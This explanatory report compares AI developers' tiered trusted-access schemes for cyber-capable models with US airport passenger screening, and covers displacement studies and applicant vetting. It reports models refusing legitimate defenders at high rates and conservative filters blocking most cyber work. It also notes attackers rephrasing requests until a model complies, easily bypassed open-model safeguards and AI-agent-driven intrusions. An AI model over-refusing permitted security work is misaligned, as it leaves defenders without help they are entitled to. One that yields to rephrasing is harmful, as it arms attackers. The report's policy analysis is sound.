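# Risk-Based Screening of Users for Access to Cyber-Capable AI Models

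## Why access to hacking-capable AI is screened, and how airports screen passengers

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find or exploit software flaws well enough to help skilled attackers or defenders. In 2026, two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began limiting the strongest of these abilities to users who pass checks on their identity and work. Other customers still get capable models, but with restrictions that block much security work. US airports have sorted passengers by risk in some form since the early 1970s and have faced some of the same problems, especially how far to trust a stranger based on a few records and what to do about people the checks misjudge.

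### The same words from a defender and an attacker

Suppose someone phones a locksmith, says they are locked out of a house in Mill Lane, and asks to be let in. A burglar could say the same thing as the householder, so the locksmith can't tell from the request alone which one is calling. The locksmith asks for other evidence, such as a driving licence with the Mill Lane address.

Such calls are common in computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the post that launched the company's first access scheme, gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner never allowed. The sender may be a programmer who wants to repair the flaws or a thief who wants to exploit them in somebody else's code, since the word "my" doesn't prove ownership. A request that a defender and an attacker could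 make in the same words is called dual-use.

Defenders cannot limit themselves to harmless requests. A direct way for a team to check that a repair works is to attack a test copy of the system, which requires an exploit (code that makes use of a flaw). OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answer to an identically worded request can depend on the user's level of access. One example asks for a working exploit of a publicly documented flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. On an ordinary account, either a filter flagged the conversation or the model declined and offered safer aids, such as a scanner for affected versions. On a vetted account, the same model wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When asked to use the exploit on a live machine, the model refused even on the vetted account,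 while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant trained to refuse less, built the tool and tried it on a local test service. OpenAI picked these examples to explain its product, so they don't show how consistently the system behaves.

The text of a request is sometimes enough to justify refusing it. OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as help with stealing credentials, and Anthropic prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, even from thoroughly vetted users. But attackers have no reason to state their intent. For the many requests that could be either malicious or legitimate, a developer needs to know who is asking, which systems they plan to act on, and whether the owners of those systems have agreed.

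An identity check is less conclusive for an AI developer than for a locksmith. A document can confirm that the locksmith's customer lives at the address, but not what a penetration tester (someone whom clients pay to break into their systems and report the weak points) will do next month. Verifying identity does make it more likely that the developer is giving access to a legitimate user, and it identifies a person to hold to account.

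### Safeguards, tiers and the ways to be wrong

Developers use safeguards to limit what a model will do. They train the model to refuse some requests, run classifiers (separate automated filters that scan for signs of harm), and have staff review some of what the filters flag. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative and says they block most cyber work.

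Trained refusals and filters can operate independently. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed requests about advanced attack techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5% of them. For vetted users without the system-level filters, the figure rose only to 2.0%, because the model's training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

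A trusted-access tier is a level of approval at which a vetted user meets fewer safeguards or gets a more capable model. Applicants first go through a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a banking term for verifying who a customer is and what risk they pose before providing a service. To verify their identity, individuals who apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* present a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Assessing risk is less mechanical, and a company with genuine papers can still be turned down. The October version of the program's page lists, among the reasons for refusing an organisation, the danger that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to share its access.

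Any such decision, about a person or about a single request, has four possible outcomes.

| | Legitimate user or request | Malicious user or request |
|---|---|---|
| **Let through** | Correct admission | False negative |
| **Turned away or blocked** | False positive | Correct refusal |

Both kinds of error occur in practice. By August, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and Anthropic warns even approved members that its filters may block work that their tier allows. Some harmful requests also get through. In September, Anthropic (2026) published case studies of people who had abused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases don't show how often this happens, because a developer can report only the misuse it notices.

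Estimating how many errors of each kind a scheme will make requires the detection rate and the base rate. The detection rate is the share of malicious people or requests that a check catches, and the base rate is the share of malicious people among all applicants or users. A developer can test the detection rate by sending requests it knows are harmful. The base rate is much harder to learn, because an attacker who passes every check looks like any other customer.

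Even a correct refusal does not always prevent an attack, because the attacker may switch to another tool or target, an effect known as displacement. OpenAI expected this from the start. Its February post predicted that many cyber-capable models would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. Screening at one company can delay an attacker or raise their costs, but how much depends on what other tools are available.

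### The access programmes of 2026

OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most cyber-capable model. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce friction on security tasks, and teams that needed a more permissive model could request an invitation.

Anthropic limited access more narrowly. A draft blog post that it exposed by mistake in March described its new Mythos model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities (Fortune, 2026). On 7 April, it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that secure critical software, as part of Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) puts their number at about 40, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) at about 50. Anthropic later explained in *Bringing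 the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it wanted to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before models of similar ability became generally available or reached attackers.

A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI announced that it was instead expanding its programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added tiers, the highest of which gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer restrictions on security work. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves is neither practical nor appropriate. It wanted to grant access using objective criteria, with methods that included know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and to automate the process as much as possible.

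Anthropic was cautious because it judged the technology differently from OpenAI. When it announced an expansion of Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release. The two companies' positions are closer than they look from the numbers, since OpenAI also started its most permissive model with a small vetted group. They differ over how far to rely on identity checks while other safeguards remain imperfect.

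Glasswing took in 150 more organisations in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. That month the US government also began to help decide who gets access. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic took two new models offline to comply with a directive barring foreign nationals from using them. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore one of them, Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but objected to making such a process the long-term default.

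By autumn both companies had standing programmes with tiers. OpenAI split its scheme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers in August. In September it gave members first access to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. The rating means that a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Paying customers were to get Astra within days, but OpenAI limited the model's most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. On 6 October Anthropic launched a three-tier Cyber Verification Program to replace Glasswing and an earlier, single-tier version of the programme. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, at first to a small number of approved customers, as Shao reports in *OpenAI debuts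 new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

### More scrutiny for some passengers, less for others

Airports also have a dual-use problem. The box cutters that the hijackers used on 11 September 2001 were not prohibited items at the time. *Risk-Based Approaches to Airline Passenger Screening*, a March 2014 Congressional Research Service survey for the US Congress, includes this point from the Israeli security expert Raphael Ron. Ron argues that attackers can anticipate a search for listed objects, so screeners would do better to assess the person as well as the bag.

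For most of the following decade, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the attacks, nonetheless treated passengers at the checkpoint as roughly equal risks. Everyone went through primary screening, and the system selected some passengers to also undergo a stricter check called secondary screening. Staff, floor space and tolerable waiting times were limited, so the TSA could not search everyone more thoroughly. It eventually began to look both for passengers who deserved more attention and for those who could safely be given less.

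Selecting passengers for extra scrutiny is the older practice. After the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, the aviation regulator and the airlines developed the Computer-Assisted Passenger Pre-Screening system (CAPPS), introduced in the late 1990s. CAPPS searches flight reservations for patterns that might indicate a threat. Its algorithms are secret, but the indicators reportedly include one-way tickets and payment in cash. A planned successor, CAPPS II, would have scored passengers, possibly using additional government and commercial databases. The TSA abandoned it in 2004 after a dispute over privacy, data protection and redress.

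Its replacement, Secure Flight, is narrower. It compares each passenger's full name and date of birth with government terrorist watchlists. The TSA introduced it for domestic flights in 2009 and for international flights in 2010. Passengers who match the "no-fly" list may not board, and those who match the "selectee" list receive secondary screening. Congress forbade the TSA to assign risk scores by algorithm or to use commercial data beyond the airlines' own passenger records. Matching names is easier to explain and correct than scoring behaviour, but it catches only people the authorities already suspect. On the day of the 2001 attacks, the no-fly list held 12 names, and none of the hijackers was on it.

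PreCheck, a trusted traveller programme that began in October 2011, instead gives lighter screening to people whom the authorities have vetted in advance. Some frequent flyers and members of existing border programmes qualified without a separate application. In 2014, other applicants paid $85 and provided biographical details, fingerprints and photo identity documents. The TSA checked these against law-enforcement, immigration and intelligence databases and the FBI's criminal records. Certain convictions within set periods disqualified an applicant. Successful applicants received a number, valid for five years, which they entered when booking to gain access to the faster lanes. Members still went through a checkpoint, and the TSA could pick them at random for a fuller search.

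In 2008 the TSA dropped such background checks from an earlier scheme, Registered Traveler. It said they were not core to determining threats, since every passenger's name was already checked against a watchlist. The TSA brought them back with PreCheck. An AI developer's KYC check also raises the question of how much a clean record adds once known suspects have been excluded.

The Congressional Research Service treats these programmes as parts of layered screening, a series of checks, each of which should catch what the others miss. Layering works only if the checks fail for different reasons.

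### What to compare

The AI programmes most closely resemble PreCheck, in that users volunteer evidence about themselves and face fewer obstacles afterwards. But an airport looks for weapons that passengers bring, and guns are prohibited even in the faster lane, whoever carries them. An AI developer supplies the tool itself, and its filter cannot tell from a dual-use request alone whether the intended use is harmful. Unlike an airport, the developer can also change what it supplies. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can direct the model freely, so it offers Mythos 5 through products that return only a patch or a security alert.

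A passenger also goes through the checkpoint only once per departure, whereas a model's user can send many requests, and the model may work on one of them for hours or days. The developer therefore has many more chances to notice that a trusted member's behavior has changed. It has to see the traffic to do this, so Anthropic makes data retention a condition of membership, with some exemptions.

Errors also have different consequences in the two systems. A traveller whom PreCheck wrongly rejects waits in a longer queue but still flies, while a defender whom Anthropic wrongly rejects is left with public models that block most cyber work, and so may not get the capabilities they applied for. The consequences of missing an attacker are harder to compare. An attacker who gets past an airport checkpoint threatens lives within hours. One who gets past a developer's checks may obtain a working exploit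 and use it later against people unconnected to the developer, which may never learn of the attack.

Congress authorised trusted traveller programmes so that officers could spend less time on low-risk passengers and more on others, and PreCheck improves security, as distinct from convenience, only if officers make that shift. Automated filters on AI models offer no similar gain, because switching one off for a vetted penetration tester does not make it better at detecting misuse by other users. Staff time is limited at AI companies too, but vetting takes up that time before it saves any. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its middle tier within two weeks and has been running late because of high demand. Trusting a user mainly gives a developer fewer false positives, and monitoring everyone else more closely takes extra work.

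## Deciding which capabilities to restrict, and in how many tiers

Before restricting a capability, an AI developer needs to ask whether attackers could get it elsewhere. If they could, the restriction will prevent few attacks but still inconvenience legitimate users. The answer can differ between capabilities, and it changes as other models improve.

### What attackers can use instead

The most likely substitute for a restricted model is an open-weight one, because its developer can't screen the people who download it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023 and has consistently found the best closed models ahead of open-weight ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed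 models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

The research group Epoch AI also puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at roughly half a year, based on its own index of cyber capability. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on that index, scores where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI measure different things, so comparing their figures can't show whether the gap has changed since AISI's tests.

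Cyber capabilities are advancing fast enough that a model six months behind may be unable to do something the newest models do reliably. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. OpenAI released Astra about three months after Sol. The results come from a single range, and because AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get from them.

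Some security writers think frontier models have already lost their lead. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) describes smaller open models as "just as good" as the frontier ones, especially when several run together. AISI's and Epoch's measurements contradict this claim for individual models, but they leave open what a group of smaller models could achieve. A joint evaluation from July by AISI and its American counterpart, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also contradicts the claim. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights, performed significantly below the newest closed models.

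But many attackers do not need the newest models. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers used tools that direct AI agents through an attack. The tools' makers intended them for red teaming, in which testers attack a system with the owner's permission. The best known of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

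The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of the tools, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API is the interface through which software sends requests to a company's model. The tools made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper to run, but they gave the attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked, and the weaknesses exploited were not new. The agency thought that standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

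Tighter limits on the strongest models would therefore have stopped few of these attacks. An older open model can find a password key that somebody forgot to remove. Resold access is a separate problem that requires better account controls, since the buyer may be using a closed model against its developer's rules. Martin doesn't say how much of the misuse involved open models and how much involved resold access, so a developer can't use the article to estimate how much misuse better account controls would prevent.

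The result of the counterfactual test thus depends on the task. A developer that refuses to help search for exposed keys barely hinders attackers, who can already do this. Withholding a model's ability to break into a hardened network without human help may deny them something that no open model yet supplies.

### What metal detectors did to hijackings

Airports offer some of the oldest evidence about what attackers do when one method becomes harder. US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors on 5 January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Hijackings worldwide then fell sharply from more than 16 a quarter. But would-be hijackers may have switched to other kinds of attack, so terrorism as a whole did not necessarily fall.

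Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked for such a switch in quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They separated the attacks by type and evaluated six policies, of which metal detectors were one. Their method combines vector autoregression, which predicts several series from one another's past, with intervention analysis, which estimates how a series shifts when a policy begins. In simplified form the model is

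*y*ₜ = *a* + *B*₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + *B*ₚ*y*ₜ₋ₚ + *cD*ₜ + *e*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ lists the number of attacks of each type in quarter *t*, and *a* is a constant for each type. The *B* terms describe how earlier attacks of every type predict the present ones. *D*ₜ is 0 before the detectors arrived and 1 afterwards, so *c* measures the shift in each type of attack that earlier attacks don't explain. *e*ₜ is what remains unexplained. If terrorists replaced hijackings with kidnappings, *c* would be negative for hijackings and positive for kidnappings.

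The results followed that pattern. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, reports that after the detectors came in, there were 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents that did not involve planes, and 7 more assassinations. The two increases add up to more than the decrease, but threats and attacks on diplomats also became less common, so these three figures don't show the net change.

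Similarly, after the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on US diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and soldiers outside the compounds increased.

Detectors spread quickly around the world, so the study had no comparable set of airports without them, and anything else that changed in early 1973 could have affected its estimates. The study also uses totals, so it can show that kidnappings rose as hijackings fell, but not that the same groups switched from one to the other.

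Later reviewers pooled this study with four others. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database that rates crime-prevention measures, they found that tighter airport security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. Each change was statistically significant, but the combined effect on all attacks was not, so the reviewers could not tell whether terrorism overall had risen or fallen. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they are closer to several analyses of one episode than to independent tests.

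However, the more recent *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) tested whether attacks on US targets abroad increased as those at home declined after the security measures that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. It found no support for this, and concluded that the measures had a large influence on targets outside the country as well as inside it. Both this finding and Enders and Sandler's can be right, because Enders and Sandler tested for a change of method rather than a change of place. Developers should therefore estimate the risk of displacement for each restriction rather than assume that displacement makes restrictions pointless.

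Even when attackers switch, the defender may still benefit. Sandler argues that security spending brings a return if it diverts an attack to a target where fewer people would die. The AI equivalent is an attacker who has to use a weaker model. Switching is easier for this attacker than it was for the hijacker, because only the tool has to change. The new tool may even be cheaper. The Decoder, reporting on AISI's comparison, notes that open models cost much less to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. The attacker does lose about six months of progress, so a restriction is most valuable for tasks at which a six-month-old model fails.

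Sandler also describes how terrorists got around the detectors by using plastic guns and bottles of flammable liquid. Other groups learned of these methods from news reports. Sandler therefore prefers policies that reduce terrorists' resources, which should reduce attacks of every kind, over barriers against a single method. Open-weight models spread much as these methods did, since a developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded. In computer security, repairing flaws comes closest to the kind of policy Sandler prefers, because an attacker can't use a fixed flaw, whichever model the attacker has.

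### The tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two proposals from 2025 anticipated the schemes that developers now run. Wybitul's *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) suggests that developers give only verified users access to dual-use outputs, which could reduce both false positives and false negatives. The paper presents a conceptual framework and does not test a working system.

In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes "differential access". A developer would promote access, manage it, or deny it by default, with stricter approaches for more dangerous capabilities. The choice would also depend on defenders' roles and how mature their security work is. Even under the strictest approach, the developer would give defenders priority so they could prepare before attackers obtained similar capabilities.

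Project Glasswing was close to denial by default with an exception for defenders. The current programmes mostly manage access. The table compares the tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI offer.

| Tier | Permitted work | Models | Who can join, and user limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: Defense Access** | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, building ways to detect attacks, ranking and confirming reported flaws | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later versions | Organisations and individuals; no default limit |
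| **Anthropic: Red Team Access** | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, imitating known attackers, developing exploits and other offensive tools | Same as Defense Access | Organisations only; 75 users |
| **Anthropic: Specialized Access** | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Same as Defense Access | Organisations only; 25 users |
| **OpenAI: Daybreak Blue** | Ranking flaws, reviewing code, malware analysis, detecting attacks, incident response, checking that patches work | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier general models | Organisations and individuals; no limit stated |
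| **OpenAI: Daybreak Red** | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled research into vulnerabilities | Fewer refusals on the newer general models too, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra; access to GPT-5.6-Cyber | Organisations, with a few individual exceptions; no limit stated |
| **OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber approval** | As for Daybreak Red | GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval; no limit stated |

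Anthropic and OpenAI both leave ordinary defensive programming outside their tiers. Anyone can use Anthropic's general models to review code, patch known problems and sort through security alerts, and OpenAI expects people to do secure programming on a standard account.

The companies sort applicants mainly by what they intend to do, and less by how important they are. Anthropic tells most operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity companies, to apply for its lowest tier, Defense Access. That tier covers finding and repairing flaws, which is what a team defending a power grid usually needs to do. The highest tier, Specialized Access, is for teams that attack critical infrastructure with permission, including power grids, flight operating systems and the systems banks use for transfers between them. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier together with the US government.

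Some activities remain off limits in every tier. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system so that nobody can use it), physical damage, extortion and election interference. OpenAI forbids members to compromise a computer system with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond the authorisation they have. The outcome could differ for a company that wants to test whether its own website would survive a denial-of-service attack, because the owner's permission matters a great deal under OpenAI's rule, while Anthropic mentions no exception for owners.

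### Few tiers or many

With a single tier, a developer has to give an analyst who studies malware the same access as a team that writes exploits, which will be either more than the analyst needs or too little for the team. Extra tiers reduce this mismatch. Anthropic also lets fewer people hold each approval as the permitted work gets more dangerous, and tells organisations to reserve Specialized Access for the small group whose work Red Team Access still blocks. This leaves fewer accounts to steal and fewer insiders who might misuse them.

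Tiers also make slow decisions less disruptive. An organisation that applies for Red Team Access and qualifies for Defense Access can use that lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its application. With only one tier, it would have no access until the review ended.

Each additional tier creates another boundary, and some boundaries separate tasks that belong to the same job. Anthropic puts confirming a reported flaw in Defense Access and developing exploits in Red Team Access. But a defender often confirms a flaw by exploiting it on a test system. If no exploit exists yet, someone has to write one, and it isn't obvious which tier covers that work. OpenAI similarly puts checking a patch in Blue and vulnerability research in Red. Cases like these will produce refusals that neither company intended, and a scheme with more tiers will have more of them.

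OpenAI varies a member's freedom by model as well as by tier. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol they face the same safeguards as the public unless their organisation also has Red approval and they switch it on. On GPT-6 Astra, which falls in between, Blue members get fewer refusals only if their organisation has Red approval. OpenAI does not explain these settings, but they fit the counterfactual test. The older and weaker a model is, the sooner attackers can get an open-weight equivalent, and the less a developer gains by restricting it. The disadvantage is that a security team has to keep track of which models it can use for which tasks, and the answer may change with each release.

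Approval also does not take effect automatically at OpenAI. An administrator has to enable it for particular users or projects, and in the Codex programming app the user then switches it on for a request. The switch is off by default, so even a penetration tester with the highest approval can do routine programming under the standard safeguards.

### Fewer refusals or a separate model

Anthropic offers the same models in all three tiers and adjusts the safeguards. OpenAI does the same with its general models, but it also trains separate cyber models to refuse less. Switching off the filters isn't enough to create a permissive tier if the model's training still makes it refuse, as GPT-5.6 Sol's low completion rate without filters shows.

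A separate model lets the developer screen users again before giving them access. Approval for Daybreak Red does not include GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most capable cyber model, so an organisation that turns on Red for the wrong project by mistake does not expose that model. The developer can also withdraw a specialised model without affecting its ordinary customers.

Under this arrangement, defenders who depend on the specialised line had to wait for the new generation, because GPT-6 Cyber came out about two months after GPT-6 Astra. They also have to switch models when OpenAI retires one. Only existing customers can still use GPT-5.5-Cyber, and OpenAI will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027.

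Anthropic used a different kind of separation for the general public with Claude Fable 5, making its Mythos-class model widely available but blocking dual-use cyber work. Ordinary customers got the model's other abilities without waiting for Anthropic to decide whom to trust with hacking. A developer could also try to remove the hacking ability from the model itself, but a model has to recognise an exploitable flaw to repair it. Schneier on Security argues that removal won't work and compares it to teaching doctors to treat poisonings without teaching them about poisons.

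### Internal use or products for customers

Many organisations don't have a security team that could use a trusted-access tier. They buy protection from other firms, so a developer has to decide whether those firms may use a restricted model to serve their customers. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal work and directs companies that want to build something for customers to a separate partner programme. Anthropic also makes internal use the default, but accepts applications for two kinds of external use.

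In a managed service, the security firm's staff operate Claude, check what it produces and hand over a finished result. The customer never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. The customer does operate what Anthropic calls a constrained product, but can use it only for a set defensive task. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model freely.

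Anthropic itself sells a product of this sort, Claude Security, which it began running on Mythos 5 in August. The product scans a customer's code and returns each flaw with its category, severity rating, confidence level and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch.

This design could reach far more defenders than the tiers can, because a hospital doesn't have to prove that it employs penetration testers. It also takes away attackers' most useful tactic, which is to keep rephrasing a request until the model complies. But the output is still dual-use, because an attacker could use a ranked list of severe flaws to decide where to start. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, and the value of that condition depends on how well Anthropic can establish ownership. Much software also contains open-source components that thousands of other organisations use,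 so someone who scans their own program may find a flaw that affects those organisations too.

### What the delay is worth

Anthropic wanted Glasswing to give defenders a head start in finding flaws, using a tool that most attackers lacked. Mythos Preview was released on 7 April, so if open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, attackers could expect a freely available equivalent between early August and early November. Schneier on Security is more sceptical but gives a similar estimate for a related measure, saying that having closed models report malicious prompts to the authorities would gain "a few months at best".

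Whether a few months is enough depends on how quickly people can make repairs. In *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create*, Ji and Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that it is. They accept that AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but argue that it is harder to make sure the patches work and to install them without breaking anything. This is especially true in critical infrastructure, where systems are fragile and must keep running, and staff are scarce. A model can find a flaw in a water company's control software overnight, but the company may have to wait months to install the fix.

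Ji and Lohn conclude more broadly that controls on access "can only ever be a temporary solution", because other developers catch up, some publish their weights, and anyone with enough computing power can then modify those models. They want the US government to lead a long-term defensive effort to measure how exposed systems are, test them under attack and shorten their recovery time. Uren (2026) made a similar case a month earlier in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

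The central claim is hard to dispute, though both articles make the window look shorter than it was. Ji and Lohn cite early research suggesting that GLM-5.2 might match the latest American models at cyber tasks, whereas AISI measured a lag of several months. A temporary measure can still be useful, because a flaw that a defender repairs in June stays repaired when attackers get a better model in October. Slow installation strengthens the case for giving defenders a head start, since the organisations that take longest to apply a patch most need to hear of it early.

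Ji and Lohn's main example is also less selective than a tiered programme. They criticise the export controls that the US government placed on Anthropic's models and later revoked. Those controls kept the models from many legitimate users abroad, whereas a trusted-access tier tries to let such users in. The same distinction applies to an open letter, described in Scientific American, in which dozens of security experts and executives urged the government to lift its restrictions, arguing that cutting off access could slow the people who find and fix flaws before hackers exploit them. A tiered scheme answers this objection only to the extent that it admits defenders quickly and rarely turns them away by mistake.

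Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises a problem that better vetting would not solve. When a few companies decide who may use the strongest models, they gain power over everyone who depends on those models, and competition and transparency suffer. The think tank also argues that government and industry are spending on restrictions while neglecting measures that would make society more resilient. This second argument is weaker, because a developer can restrict access and also fund resilience. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations through Glasswing, and in August it set aside a further $35 million in credits for people who secure open-source software. Those sums are small relative to the problem that Ji and Lohn describe, but Anthropic was able to commit them while restricting access.

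The arguments on both sides support narrower restrictions than most customers now face. Conservative filters that block most cyber work cover many tasks that attackers can already do with open models, and for those tasks the filters mainly hinder defenders. The case for restriction is much stronger for abilities such as breaking into Zero Energy, at least while only closed models have them. Once an open-weight model can solve Zero Energy, a developer that still withholds that ability will be keeping it mostly from people who follow the rules.

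## Checking who applicants are and whether they qualify

After restricting a capability, a developer has to decide which applicants may use it. An application can provide evidence of four things: identity (who the applicant is), competence (whether they can do security work), authorisation (whether a system's owner has agreed to let them test it) and intent (what they plan to do with the model). Developers care most about intent, but it is the hardest of the four to establish from documents.

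Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program shows in some detail how such a check works, because the company publishes lists of what it wants from different kinds of applicant.

### An application, step by step

Anthropic takes applications through an online portal, where applicants first choose to apply as an individual or a business. The business route also covers charities, universities and government teams, and each organisation sends a single application through one of its account administrators. Individuals can join only Defense Access, the lowest tier, and applicants can't edit or cancel a form once they submit it.

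The next step is the identity check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, applicants need an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies, screenshots, digital licences and employee badges don't count. Persona, an identity-checking company, collects the images on Anthropic's behalf. The document shows only that a government has recorded a person under that name, and the selfie shows only that the applicant looks like the person in the photo.

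Someone applying on behalf of an organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Anthropic can look these up in a company register. These details help confirm the organisation's identity, but they don't reveal who controls it.

Applicants then describe their security work and how they will use Claude. This description is the application's most direct evidence of intent, but a malicious applicant could write the same thing.

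An individual who hunts for bugs in their spare time can get Defense Access by verifying their identity, accepting the terms and attesting to some basic security controls. They don't have to prove any competence. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It will know little about a new member beyond their identity, which is easier to justify for a tier that doesn't extend to developing exploits.

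Red Team Access does, and the evidence lists are longer. A penetration-testing firm can apply with a single credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm that has no such credential needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
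- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the last 12 months

An in-house red team must show that its employer runs a serious security programme. The evidence can be the cybersecurity section of an annual report, a current certificate or audit report under a recognised standard, or a bug bounty programme (which pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for at least 12 months. The team must also give its name, leader and approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Finally, it needs one proof of skill, which can be certified members, public research or talks, or a redacted report of an internal test. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

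The last items are security controls, which protect an account from outsiders. For Defense Access, an organisation attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys, the passwords that let software use the model, at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it also attests that it limits outbound network connections, controls the devices its testers use and runs background checks.

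Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they are authorized to test critical systems, and they must list the activities that Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Anthropic sets no target time for these decisions. Anyone it turns down can apply again after seven days.

The table sorts the evidence by what it supports and how far Anthropic has to take the applicant's word for it.

| Evidence | Who provides it | What it supports | Basis |
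|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and selfie | Individuals, and the person applying for an organisation | Identity | Persona's check |
| Legal name, address and registration number | Organisations | Identity | Public register |
| Registration at least a year old | Small testing firm | Identity | Public register |
| Public information about services | Small testing firm | Competence | Applicant's word, in public |
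| Offensive security certifications | Small testing firm; optional for in-house team | Competence | Issuer's records |
| Redacted report, statement of work or client reference | Small testing firm; in-house team may offer an internal report | Competence, and authorisation for a past test | Document that is hard to check in full |
| Annual report, certificate, audit or bug bounty | In-house team | Employer's identity and competence | Mostly public or third-party records |
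| Team's name, leader and size | In-house team | Identity | Applicant's word |
| Confirmation that someone approves each test | In-house team | Authorisation | Applicant's word |
| Description of work | Everyone | Intent, and some competence | Applicant's word |
| Security controls | Everyone | None of the four, except that background checks bear slightly on intent | Applicant's word, with some technical enforcement |

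### What the evidence can establish

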